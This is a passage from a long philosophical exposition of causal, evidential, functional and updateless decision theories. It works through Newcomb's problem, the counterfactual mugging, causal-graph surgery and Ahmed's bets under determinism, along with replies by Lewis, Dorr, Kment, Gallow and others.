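On the usual account, such a sentence is true if O holds in the closest possible worlds where the agent does A, meaning those most like the actual world. Kment explains that defenders of CDT usually take these worlds to share the actual past until about the moment of choice. The predictor either filled the box or left it empty yesterday, so its contents are the same in the closest world where the agent takes one box and the closest world where it takes both. The agent's credence in "if I took one box, it would be full" is therefore its credence that the box is full, which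 is c in the calculation above.

This result depends on which worlds count as close. In Gallow's example, you faced a perfect predictor, took both boxes and left with $1,000. You could say that if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would have $1,000,000. You could also say that if you had taken one box, the predictor would still have predicted that you would take both, and you would have nothing. Many people can hear either sentence as true. CDT requires the second reading, in which the prediction stays the same, and its defenders have to specify that reading because ordinary English allows both.

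Gibbard and Harper's version also has trouble with chance. Suppose someone charges you $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you take the bet, you will lose either $99 or $100. But if you decline and nobody tosses the coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both untrue. An agent who is sure of this gives each a credence of zero, so the bet's expected utility is zero, the same as declining, even though taking the bet guarantees a loss.

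Lewis avoided the problem in 1981 with what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what it does now. The agent is usually unsure which hypothesis is true, so it averages over them:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × V(A and K)

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K. A hypothesis can include chances. In the case of the bet, it can state that taking the bet would give a 50% chance of losing $99 and a 50% chance of losing $100, so the bet is worth −$99.50.

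A dependency hypothesis is in effect a list that pairs each available action with an outcome, and the agent is uncertain which list is right. In Newcomb's problem, each of the two actions has two possible payoffs, so there are four possible lists.

| Payoff for one box | Payoff for both | Would the contents depend on the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | No, the box is full either way |
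| $0 | $1,000 | No, the box is empty either way |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Yes, it is full only if the agent takes one box |
| $0 | $1,001,000 | Yes, it is full only if the agent takes both |

A follower of CDT is certain that nothing it does now affects a box the predictor filled yesterday, so it divides its credence between the top two lists. It has therefore ruled out the third list, the only one that favours taking one box, before doing any arithmetic.

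Other versions of CDT change the details. Brian Skyrms has the agent average over the factors it can't influence, to avoid relying on unexplained counterfactuals. Joyce doubts that there is always a fact even about the chances. For example, he thinks no particular number is the right chance that a child you never have would have become a dentist. Even so, Gallow shows that all these versions assign the same utilities under a few assumptions, which Newcomb's problem satisfies.

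Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that the theory's name is misleading, and that counterfactual decision theory is different from causal decision theory and better. In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken and someone else has already thrown a rock at it. Their rock will break the window unless you throw your own, which would knock theirs aside and then break the window itself. Your throw would cause the window to break, so if you should act to cause good results, it seems you should throw. But the window will break whatever you do, so throwing is a waste of effort.

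Gallow agrees that you shouldn't throw but denies that CDT implies otherwise. Your throw would cause the window to break, but whether you throw has no influence on whether it breaks. Gallow argues that the founders of CDT mostly had influence in mind, and notes that nearly all of them stated the theory with counterfactuals. So this part of the dispute is largely about what to call the theory. A smaller disagreement is about chance. Hedden thinks that where there is no fact about what the outcome would be, there is also no fact about what its chance would be.

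### Surgery on a causal graph

Intervention is another way to define Cr_A for CDT, and a computer can carry it out. The agent represents its beliefs as a graph, with an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes. It gives each value of a variable a probability conditional on every combination of values the variable's direct causes might have. Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives the probability of any complete history. To set a variable, the agent deletes the arrows into it, gives it the chosen value, leaves the other variables' conditional probabilities unchanged, and works out the consequences along the remaining arrows.

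Pearl's standard example has a season that affects both rain and a garden sprinkler, neither of which affects the other. Suppose for illustration that the dry and wet seasons are equally likely, the sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 20% of wet-season days, and it rains on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of wet-season days. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should conclude that there is an 80% chance that it is the dry season, so the chance of rain is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Someone who switches the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season. Their action removes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler in Pearl's causal diagram, so the seasons remain equally likely and the chance of rain is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 35%.

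In a graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition has one arrow to its action and another to the forecast, and the forecast determines what is in the box. Let d stand for the disposition and a for the action. A follower of EDT works out the probability that the box is full as

Σ Cr(d given a) × Cr(full given d)

An agent that sets a by surgery has cut the arrow from d to a, so its action is no longer evidence about d. It uses

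Σ Cr(d) × Cr(full given d)

The only difference is that Cr(d) replaces Cr(d given a). If the agent thinks both dispositions equally likely, the result is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50% for either action, as it was with imaging.

Surgery produces credences for comparing options, but they can be poor forecasts. In an example from Arbital, an infection makes people fond of cats, and you are deciding whether to pet a cat that a vet has declared free of it. You have a 10% chance of already being infected, but anyone who saw you pet the cat would raise that to 20%. Being healthy is worth $100 to you and petting the cat is worth $1. With surgery, petting is worth 0.9 × 100 + 1 = $91 and not petting is worth $90, so you pet the cat. Once you have, you should expect only 0.8 × 100 + 1 = $81. The comparison was right to favor petting, but the values it gave both options seem too high.

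Pearl thinks causal models have settled what the probability of an outcome under an action should be. It can't be the conditional probability, since anyone who relied on that would tamper with barometers to prevent storms, or stay away from the doctor to avoid being seriously ill. Causal models handle the barometer well because everyone agrees which variable the person is changing, but people disagree about that in Newcomb's problem.

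### Three places to cut

In the LessWrong post *Decision theory*, Anna Salamon points out that an agent using Pearl's method still has to choose which variable represents its decision. She says it could intervene on its action, on the physical circuitry between its senses and its movements, or, as in timeless decision theory, on the output of its algorithm, wherever something runs or predicts that algorithm.

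An agent that intervenes on its action follows CDT and takes both boxes. An agent that intervenes on its internal make-up takes one box, because changing its make-up changes the forecast, as it did in the three-bit world. An agent that intervenes on its algorithm's output also takes one box, because the predictor made its forecast by working out what the algorithm would do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares give it the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. When the players are two runs of one program on separate computers, with the same inputs, they have separate physical innards but share an algorithm.

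| What the agent varies | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma between two runs of one program |
|---|---|---|
| Its action | Takes both boxes | Defects |
| Its innards | Takes one box | Defects, unless its innards physically affect the other run |
| Its algorithm's output | Takes one box | Cooperates |

The circuits in one computer have no effect on the circuits in the other, so an agent that imagines changing its own circuits holds the other player's move fixed and does better by defecting. An agent that imagines a different output from the program imagines both moves changing, so it compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates. An agent following EDT also cooperates, because its own cooperation is excellent evidence that the other run is cooperating.

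Defecting in this game pays $1,000 more than cooperating if the other player's move is held fixed, whichever move that is, so it is often called the dominant choice. An agent that varies the algorithm's output doesn't hold the other move fixed, so it doesn't make this comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance can't be a neutral test between theories, because each way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. That seems right, but it gives defenders of CDT no reason to give up their theory, since they think holding the other move fixed is correct.

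In a comment, Salamon says that in all three methods, the agent treats the variable it operates on as unrelated to everything except that variable's effects. So the agent that operates on its innards also ignores some correlations. If a factory made two robots from one blueprint, a robot considering a change to its own circuits would not count the shared blueprint as a reason to expect the same change in the other robot.

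### Calculators and lesions

FDT develops the option of varying the algorithm's output, which Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call the output of the agent's decision function. If do() marks a variable that the agent sets by surgery, and F is this output, then followers of the three theories maximize different expectations of V:

EDT: E(V given A)

CDT: E(V given do(A))

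FDT: E(V given do(F = A))

All three give the same result in cases like the exam, where whatever correlates with the action does so because the action causes it.

Yudkowsky and Soares use pocket calculators to explain what should change along with F. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both display 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but they agree because they compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection subjunctive dependence. Suppose both calculators also happen to be pink. If the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink. When an agent following FDT imagines acting differently, it preserves subjunctive dependence and ignores coincidences like the colour.

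In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is like the second calculator. If the agent's function outputs "one box", the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, and if it outputs "both", the box is 1% likely to be full. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as for EDT.

EDT and CDT recommend different acts in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer, while people without the lesion have a 1% chance. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does, an agent following EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so the agent refrains. These values are the same as in Newcomb's problem. An agent following CDT smokes, because smoking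 is worth $1,000 more whatever the chance of cancer.

An agent following FDT also smokes. A tumour doesn't run or predict anyone's decision procedure, so the chance of cancer stays the same when the agent imagines a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares work this out for an agent that doesn't know its own tastes, since otherwise it could tell whether it had the lesion. The agent might then be running either of two decision functions, one that values smoking and one that doesn't. If the chance of the lesion is r, the function that values smoking controls the agent's behaviour with probability r. For that function, outputting "smoke" is therefore worth r × $1,000 more than outputting "refrain".

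A follower of CDT can also distinguish the two problems if it has time to prepare. Before the predictor makes its forecast, the agent would bind itself to take one box, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box, but it would not bind itself to give up smoking, because that would not prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares use this contrast to argue that the agent should also treat the forecast and the lesion differently when it chooses.

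The smoking lesion problem is somewhat unfair to EDT. Someone who notices a craving for cigarettes already has evidence that they have the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. By this reply, known as the tickle defence, a follower of EDT who knows their own desires can smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that deterred them would disappear. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

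Their replacement involves a house that may have termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the house has termites and predicts whether the owner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter only if the house has no termites and the owner would pay, or the house has termites and the owner would refuse. The letter explains all this and asks for the $1,000.

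An owner following EDT who gets the letter reasons that paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are. It pairs paying with a loss of $1,000 and refusing with a loss of $1,000,000, so it pays. Knowing its own desires doesn't change this, because, given the letter, paying really is evidence that there are no termites. An owner following CDT refuses, since paying won't remove any termites.

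The owner following FDT asks what would follow if its decision function, given the letter, output "pay". Let t be the chance of termites before any letter arrives, and suppose the predictor never errs. If the function outputs "pay", then an owner with termites gets no letter and loses $1,000,000, while an owner without them gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", an owner with termites gets the letter and still loses $1,000,000, while an owner without them hears nothing and loses nothing. So

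EU(pay) = −t × 1,000,000 − (1 − t) × 1,000

EU(refuse) = −t × 1,000,000

and the owner refuses. The function's output affects who gets a letter but not who has termites.

### Choosing a policy

In this last calculation, an owner who already has the letter considers histories in which the letter never comes. Owners who follow EDT or CDT don't, because they treat what they have observed as settled.

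The difference matters more if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor now puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose the agent sees the $1,000,000. Followers of EDT and CDT compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent following FDT takes only the second box. It reasons that if its function output "both" on seeing a full box, it would almost certainly have found the box empty. With a 99% reliable predictor, it values the output "second box only" at about $990,000 and "both" at about $11,000.

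In the 2009 LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov describes a trustworthy predictor that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor, which you will never meet again, explains these rules and asks for the money.

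If you hold the coin toss fixed, paying leaves you $100 worse off and refusing costs nothing. If you consider the whole arrangement as it stood before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950

and being someone who refuses is worth $0. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of CDT and EDT refuse when they face the request, although they would see the value of agreeing if someone asked them beforehand.

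Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent following UDT never revises the credences it uses for choosing, whereas most agents revise theirs when they observe something and then choose using the revised ones. Dai writes Nesov's case as a short computer program with two branches. One runs the agent's algorithm and subtracts $100 if the algorithm pays. The other runs the predictor's forecast of the algorithm and adds $10,000 if the forecast is that it would pay. The agent compares how the whole program turns out under each possible output of its algorithm, and pays.

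In a later version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation it might meet. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a policy, E is a way that events might unfold, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent's algorithm implements f. The agent finds the best policy before it receives any input, and afterwards it simply looks up what the policy assigns to the input it gets. Choosing a policy as a whole helps when copies of an agent need to coordinate. Suppose a researcher shows one copy the number 1 and another the number 2, and both win a prize only if they give different answers. A single policy can assign "left" to 1 and "right" to 2. An agent that considers its answer to 1 by itself can't tell which answer is better unless it knows how it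 would answer 2.

An agent that varies its algorithm's output will still refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging if it has updated on seeing tails, because it then gives no weight to the branch with the $10,000. This may be why LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes timeless decision theory's answer as seemingly undefined. FDT varies the algorithm's output and evaluates it without updating. A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a successor to timeless decision theory and a generalization of Dai's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to state FDT in terms of policies, although they use single actions in most of their paper.

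The decision to pay involves both kinds of counterfactual that participants in the 2011 exchange confused. One is about the agent's action, and concerns what would happen if the agent refused, given that it is in fact going to pay. The other is about chance, and concerns what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. An agent following CDT can answer the question about the coin, but once it has seen tails, the answer doesn't affect its choice. An agent following UDT gives the heads branch half the weight in its calculation. It doesn't control how the coin lands, but it includes heads because its policy affects how much it would have received in that case.

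Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in almost all parallel worlds, so there are almost none where it landed heads and another version of you is $10,000 richer. If you pay, the benefit is almost entirely in a history that didn't happen.

An agent that gives weight to histories that didn't happen must decide which ones to include. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader invents a rival predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the original one. Suppose the agent starts with probability n of meeting No-mega and 1 − n of meeting the original predictor. A policy of paying is then worth (1 − n) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth n × $10,000, so the agent should pay only if n is less than about 33%. An updateless agent keeps its starting probabilities, so it still counts No-mega after meeting the original predictor. A defender of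 UDT can reply that the probability of No-mega is far below 33%, at least in a world where the original predictor is known to operate. But the agent's action-outcome pairs then depend on its starting credences about predictors it may never meet.

The table below compares the theories. In the Newcomb payoffs, the predictor is 99% reliable and c is the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. In the counterfactual mugging, the coin has already landed tails.

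| Theory | What the agent varies | What it holds fixed | Pairs in Newcomb's problem | Pairs in the counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Its action, and its credence in whatever the action is evidence for | What it has observed | One box: $990,000. Both: $11,000 | Pay: −$100. Refuse: $0 |
| CDT | Its action, and whatever the action influences | What it has observed, and everything the action doesn't influence | One box: c × $1,000,000. Both: c × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Pay: −$100. Refuse: $0 |
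| FDT | The output of its decision function, wherever anything runs or predicts it | Everything that doesn't depend on that output | One box: $990,000. Both: $11,000 | Pay: $4,950. Refuse: $0 |
| UDT | Its whole policy | The credences it had before observing anything | One box: $990,000. Both: $11,000 | Pay: $4,950. Refuse: $0 |

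## If the laws are deterministic, what would have happened had you acted otherwise?

An agent following CDT holds fixed everything that its action doesn't influence, which should include both the distant past and the laws of nature. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together determine everything that happens, including the action, so the agent can't hold both fixed while imagining a different action. Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism*, traces this problem to the logical point that several facts outside an agent's control can together imply a fact that seems to be within its control, namely what it does.

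In the three-bit version of Newcomb's problem, for instance, the agent could have taken both boxes only if its action had violated the deterministic law or its make-up had been different from the start.

### A broken law or a different past

According to the account David Lewis published in 1979, if you had acted otherwise, the actual laws would have been broken briefly. The closest history in which you act otherwise matches the actual one until shortly before your choice. Then a small event occurs that the actual laws don't allow, such as a few extra neurons firing, and you act differently. Lewis called this event a miracle. After it, everything obeys the actual laws again.

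Cian Dorr, David Albert and Barry Loewer, among others, hold the laws fixed instead. On their view, if you had acted otherwise, the past would have been slightly different all the way back to the beginning of the universe. The differences would mostly have been microscopic, so recorded history would have been the same. Rovelli's branches, which share a large-scale past but differ in microscopic detail, are histories of this sort.

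Both answers are awkward. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, objects that on Lewis's account, our best theories of fundamental physics would have been false if you had merely decided to read something else. The rival account implies, just as strangely, that the early universe would have been different.

People reason both ways in everyday speech, so it doesn't settle the matter. In an example from Frank Jackson, you are standing on top of a tall building with no safety net below. A friend says that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you don't want to die, so if you jumped, there would be a net. Your friend holds the missing net fixed, while you hold your wishes fixed, and both claims seem true. CDT needs the friend's way of reasoning, and Lewis and Dorr both offer ways to make it precise under determinism.

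For most decisions, it doesn't matter which of them is right. The student deciding whether to study compares the same two outcomes either way, because the student doesn't care about a few stray neurons or where some particles were billions of years ago. The philosopher Arif Ahmed found decisions in which it does matter, by letting the agent bet on the past or on the laws themselves.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

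An agent is certain that determinism is true and has to choose between two bets, A1 and A2. Both depend on P, the proposition that the state of the world at some time in the distant past, together with the actual laws, determines that the agent takes A2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Gain $10 | Lose $1 |
| A2 | Gain $2 | Lose $10 |

Suppose the agent follows CDT and imagines its options in Lewis's way. Its choice makes no difference to the past, or to what the past and the actual laws determine, so it uses the same credence in P for both bets. If that credence is p, then

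EU(A1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

EU(A2) = 2p − 10(1 − p) = 12p − 10

A1 is better by 9 − p, which is at least $8 whatever the agent believes about P. The agent takes A1.

But two of the four cells in the table can't come about. If P is true, the agent takes A2, which rules out gaining $10 with A1. If P is false, the past and the laws determine that the agent takes A1, which rules out losing $10 with A2. The only outcomes the laws allow are losing $1 with A1 and gaining $2 with A2. A CDT agent can work this out beforehand and still takes A1. Ahmed (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, concludes that CDT recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose over one it is certain to win, and so "stands refuted".

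An agent following EDT takes A2. P is certainly false given A1 and certainly true given A2, so the agent values the bets at −$1 and $2, respectively.

The case has the same form as Newcomb's problem, since one option is better in each column. It is therefore a problem for people who take both boxes, because they can't simply drop the principle that led them to A1. But a predictor that is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong, so a few people who take both boxes find the million, whereas taking A1 never wins under determinism.

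### A bet on the laws

Ahmed's other case is simpler. You are highly confident of a theory L, which states a complete set of deterministic laws. Someone asks whether L is true. You must affirm or deny it, and you care only about speaking the truth. It seems obvious that you should affirm L.

On Lewis's account, however, if L is true, it would have been false had you given the other answer. The past would have been the same, so your answer would have needed a miracle. The table shows what follows, assuming that if L is false, your answer wouldn't make it true.

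| The facts | If you affirm L | If you deny L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and you affirm it | You speak truly | You would speak truly, because a miracle would have made L false |
| L is true and you deny it | You would speak falsely, because a miracle would have made L false | You speak falsely |
| L is false | You speak falsely | You speak truly |

Denying L is as good as affirming it in the top two rows and better in the bottom row. So if you give any credence to L being false, CDT with Lewis's miracles favours denying L, even if you are 99% sure that L is true.

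### Would it help to keep the laws?

Dorr's view seems to solve both problems. In the bet on the laws, L would still have been true if you had denied it, so you should affirm it. In the bet on the past, if you took A1, the past would have been one that leads to A1 under the actual laws. P would then be false, and you would lose $1. By the same reasoning, you would gain $2 if you took A2, so you should take A2. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (EDC, ch.5), notes that these are the answers Ahmed prefers, but Ahmed objects to basing a decision theory on counterfactual dependence that isn't causal.

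Kment's more damaging objection is that a small change to the bet brings the problem back. Ahmed's P combines the actual laws with whatever the past would have been. Kment's replacement, P2, combines the actual past with whatever the laws would have been. Like P, it is true if the two together determine the second bet. On the keep-the-laws view, the laws would have been the same whatever the agent did, so P2 is always about the actual past and the actual laws, and its truth doesn't depend on the choice. The agent therefore uses the same credence in P2 for both bets, and the same arithmetic leads it to a bet it is certain to lose.

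Gallow describes a more direct case. You are certain that the initial conditions of the universe were c. Bet a pays $10 if they were c and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if they were c and $11 otherwise. Surely you should take a. But suppose you work out what would have happened had you chosen otherwise by keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary. If you take a, you get $10, but you think you would have got $11 from b, because the initial conditions would have been different. If you take b, you get $1, but you think you would have got nothing from a. Either way b looks better by $1, so you take b and get $1 when you could have been sure of $10.

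Lewis's view has the reverse problem with bets about whether a miracle ever occurs. An agent who is certain that none does will still take the bet that pays $1. McNamara observes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that the standard account of counterfactuals is easy to turn into counterexamples of this kind. Someone can offer an agent a bet on whichever fact it lets vary.

### Discarding results that would break a law

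Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep Lewis's counterfactuals but tell the agent to ignore some of them. In the bet on the past, it may be true that if the agent took A1, it would win $10. But if the agent knows that winning this way would break a law, this counterfactual is irrelevant to its choice, because trying to win this way is wishful thinking.

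They call their theory Selective Causal Decision Theory. For each option, the agent discards any state of the world with which the option would break a law. It then rescales its credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1, and uses the rescaled credences to work out the option's expected utility. For A1, it discards the state in which P is true, and for A2, the state in which P is false:

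EU(A1) = Cr(P is false, given that P is false) × (−1) = −1

EU(A2) = Cr(P is true, given that P is true) × 2 = 2

The agent takes A2. An agent using ordinary CDT can ignore a whole column of the table by giving that state no credence, but can't ignore just one cell within a column.

These are the same values that EDT gives, but Sandgren and Williamson deny that the theory is EDT. They say the agent discards a result because of what it believes the laws allow, not because its act would be evidence against that result. In the usual Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know of any result that would break a law, so it discards nothing and takes both boxes.

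This defence works less well when the laws guarantee that the predictor is right. In the three-bit world, an agent who knows the law would discard the histories in which it takes one box and finds it empty, or takes both and finds the million. It would then value taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that CDT can recommend taking both boxes in every version of the problem, although doing so was its main attraction.

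It is also unclear how sure the agent has to be that a result would break a law. Suppose it is only 99% confident that P determines A2 and that P's falsity determines A1. If it discards only results it is certain would break a law, it discards nothing and goes back to choosing A1. If high confidence is enough, it chooses A2, but then at some point a tiny difference in confidence must change its choice. Sandgren and Williamson also consider a rule on which the agent discards whatever it *knows* would break a law. They find all three rules plausible and don't choose between them.

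Kment's objection involves a coin, tossed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. P is as before, but now A1 pays $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and A2 pays $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. An agent who takes A1 can lawfully win if the coin landed heads and lose if it landed tails. An agent who takes A2 can lawfully win if it landed tails and lose if it landed heads. On Kment's reading, Selective Causal Decision Theory therefore discards nothing. The agent values A1 at 0.6p + 0.4 and A2 at 0.6p, so it takes A1. But it knows that if it takes A1, P is false and it has a 40% chance of winning, whereas if it takes A2, P is true and it has a 60% chance. This seems a good reason to take A2, and it suggests that the agent should discard the unlawful ways of winning, even when winning itself is lawful.

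Selective Causal Decision Theory also leaves the bet on the laws unsolved. Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, propose two ways to handle it. One is to let the agent consider impossible histories, in which the past is the same and the laws hold but the agent acts differently. The other is to describe the decision in terms that refer to the actual world, whatever the agent imagines doing. If the question is whether L is true of the actual world, then denying L wouldn't have changed the answer. Kment points out that the theory then needs a separate repair for each of the two bets, although it seems to go wrong on both for the same reason.

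### Averaging evidence and causes

On Kment's own theory, the facts that a decision doesn't affect include the laws and, if nothing causes anything earlier than itself, the past. When an agent imagines taking an option, it should keep everything it is certain is an unaffected fact. In the bet on the past, one such fact is the lawful connection that P is true if and only if the agent takes A2. Ordinary CDT keeps P but gives up this connection.

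Kment adds that the agent should assess each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it. The result is a mixture of EDT and CDT. Let D be the proposition that the unaffected facts determine whether the agent does A. Then

U(A) = w × EV(A if D) + (1 − w) × CV(A if not D)

where EV is the value EDT gives A and CV is the value that CDT gives it. The weight w is the agent's credence in D, given that the unaffected facts allow A.

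In the bet on the past, the agent is certain of D, so w is 1 and only EDT's assessment counts. The values are then −1 for A1 and 2 for A2. In the coin case, they are 0.4 for A1 and 0.6 for A2.

In Newcomb's problem, the answer now depends on what the agent thinks about determinism. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. An agent certain that the past and the laws determine its choice uses EDT's values, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. An agent certain that they don't uses CDT's values, $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both.

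Kment considers the objection that this change is too abrupt. An agent could be certain that the past gives one of its options a 99.99% chance, without determining which it takes. It would then take both boxes, and would keep doing so as the chance rose to 99.999% and beyond. Once it became certain that the past determined its choice, it would suddenly value taking one box nearly twice as much as before. Kment replies that a relevant belief has also changed suddenly. If the past leaves both options open, learning that it allows taking one box gives the agent no evidence about what is in the box. If the past determines the choice, it allows taking one box only if the agent will do so, and then the box is 99% likely to be full.

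This explains the jump, but the theory still makes it hard to justify taking both boxes. If w is the same for both options, the formula favors one box once w exceeds 1,000 / 980,000, or about 0.1%. Under that assumption, taking both boxes would be right only for an agent who is almost completely certain that determinism is false, at least about its own choice.

The theory also has a surprising consequence for a version of the bet on the laws. Suppose the agent's credences are divided as follows.

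| Hypothesis | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true, and with the past it determines that the agent denies L | 60% |
| L is true, and with the past it determines that the agent affirms L | 10% |
| L is false, and the agent has a 1 in 7 chance of affirming it | 30% |

The agent is 70% confident of L. To assess affirming L, it sets aside the top hypothesis, which doesn't allow it to affirm L. That leaves 10% for L and 30% against, so its answer would have a 1 in 4 chance of being true. To assess denying L, it sets aside the middle hypothesis. That leaves 60% for L and 30% against, so its answer would have a 1 in 3 chance of being true. The agent should therefore deny a theory that it thinks is probably true.

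Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But it is hard to accept if the agent cares only about speaking the truth, because with these numbers the agent's answer is no evidence about L. After denying L, the agent should still be 70% confident that it has just said something false. An agent following EDT would affirm L.

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2022) presents the difficulty as two questions. Should someone who is confident of a deterministic theory and cares only about the truth affirm that theory? Should someone in a Newcomb problem always take both boxes when doing so is better in every possible state of the things they can't influence? People attracted to CDT want to answer yes to both, but many existing decision theories rule that out. Kment's theory implies that the answer to both is no in some cases.

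*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) defends CDT against Elga's dilemma by treating the laws as a kind of predictor. An agent's credence about what the laws are can then depend on what it expects to do, and so can CDT's advice. Fusco uses this to avoid an assumption in Elga's proof about how the agent's credences in the two problems must come from a shared starting point.

### Keeping both the past and the laws

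Gallow tries to avoid the choice between Lewis and Dorr altogether. Gallow's version of the puzzle has four plausible claims about a deterministic world.

- If you had chosen otherwise, there would have been no miracle.
- If you had chosen otherwise, the initial conditions would have been the same.
- If you had chosen otherwise, at least one thing that is actually true would have been false.
- If some things would have been true, then whatever follows from them would also have been true.

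If the laws are deterministic, three claims about what would have happened had you acted otherwise can't all be true: there would have been no miracle (that is, no violation of the actual laws), the initial conditions would have been the same, and something that is actually true would have been false. The first two rule out the third, because under deterministic laws the same initial conditions lead to everything that actually happens. Lewis rejects the first claim, Dorr rejects the second, and Gallow rejects the third.

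Gallow argues from causal models. One model has a variable for your choice and another for whether a miracle occurs. Your choice doesn't influence whether a miracle occurs, so changing your choice in the model doesn't change the other variable, and there would have been no miracle. A separate model has variables for your choice and the initial conditions, and by the same reasoning the initial conditions would have been the same.

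But no single model can contain all three variables. A causal model needs variables that can be set independently of one another, and here the absence of a miracle and the actual initial conditions together determine the choice. Gallow has a separate reason for this requirement, which is that a model will give false counterfactuals if it treats whether a die lands on a high number and whether it lands on an odd number as fully distinct matters. So no model shows that the laws and the initial conditions would *both* have been the same, and Gallow's theory doesn't determine whether they would.

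An agent who uses these counterfactuals makes the sensible choice when betting on miracles alone or on the initial conditions alone, but bets that combine the two cause trouble. Suppose bet a pays $10 if there are no miracles and the initial conditions were c, and nothing otherwise, while bet b pays $1 if both those conditions hold and $11 otherwise. Gallow thinks it is unclear both what CDT recommends here and what the agent should do.

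Schwarz has a similar puzzle about truthfulness. Someone has strong evidence for both a deterministic theory and a description of the universe's exact initial state. They want to speak truly, and must affirm or deny the two together. Intuitively, they should affirm them. If that intuition is right, Gallow's theory gives no answer in a case that has a clear one.

Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, raises eleven objections. One is that if Gallow's agent should bet that there are no miracles, and should also bet that the initial conditions were c, it's hard to see how it could be unclear whether to accept a single bet on both. Gallow answers in the comments with a coin that you can choose whether to toss. You might reasonably pay 50 cents for a bet that wins $1 if you toss the coin and it doesn't land heads, or for one that wins $1 if you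 toss it and it doesn't land tails. But it would be foolish to bet that it will land neither heads nor tails, so two good bets don't always make a good combined one. However, the coin bets fail to combine because only one of them can win, whereas Gallow's agent is confident of winning both.

Schwarz also objects that if two models each describe part of the world's causal structure correctly, it should be possible to join them into a larger correct model. Gallow replies that this would require a theory of overlapping variables, which nobody has yet worked out. Schwarz doubts that such a theory would help. If a model included the choice, the laws and the past, changing the choice would have to produce a miracle, a different past or an impossible combination of choice, laws and past. Gallow wanted to avoid all of these answers.

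In another of Schwarz's cases, the theory seems to imply that if you had bet that a well-known historical event never happened, the event wouldn't have happened. Gallow accepts that a simplification in the published version caused this problem, and restores a condition from an earlier paper to prevent it.

### Taking A1 anyway

Some causalists accept A1. An agent who takes A1 loses $1 but judges that, because P was false, A2 would have lost $10. An agent who takes A2 gains $2 but could have had $10 by taking A1. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem say much the same about the million they didn't get.

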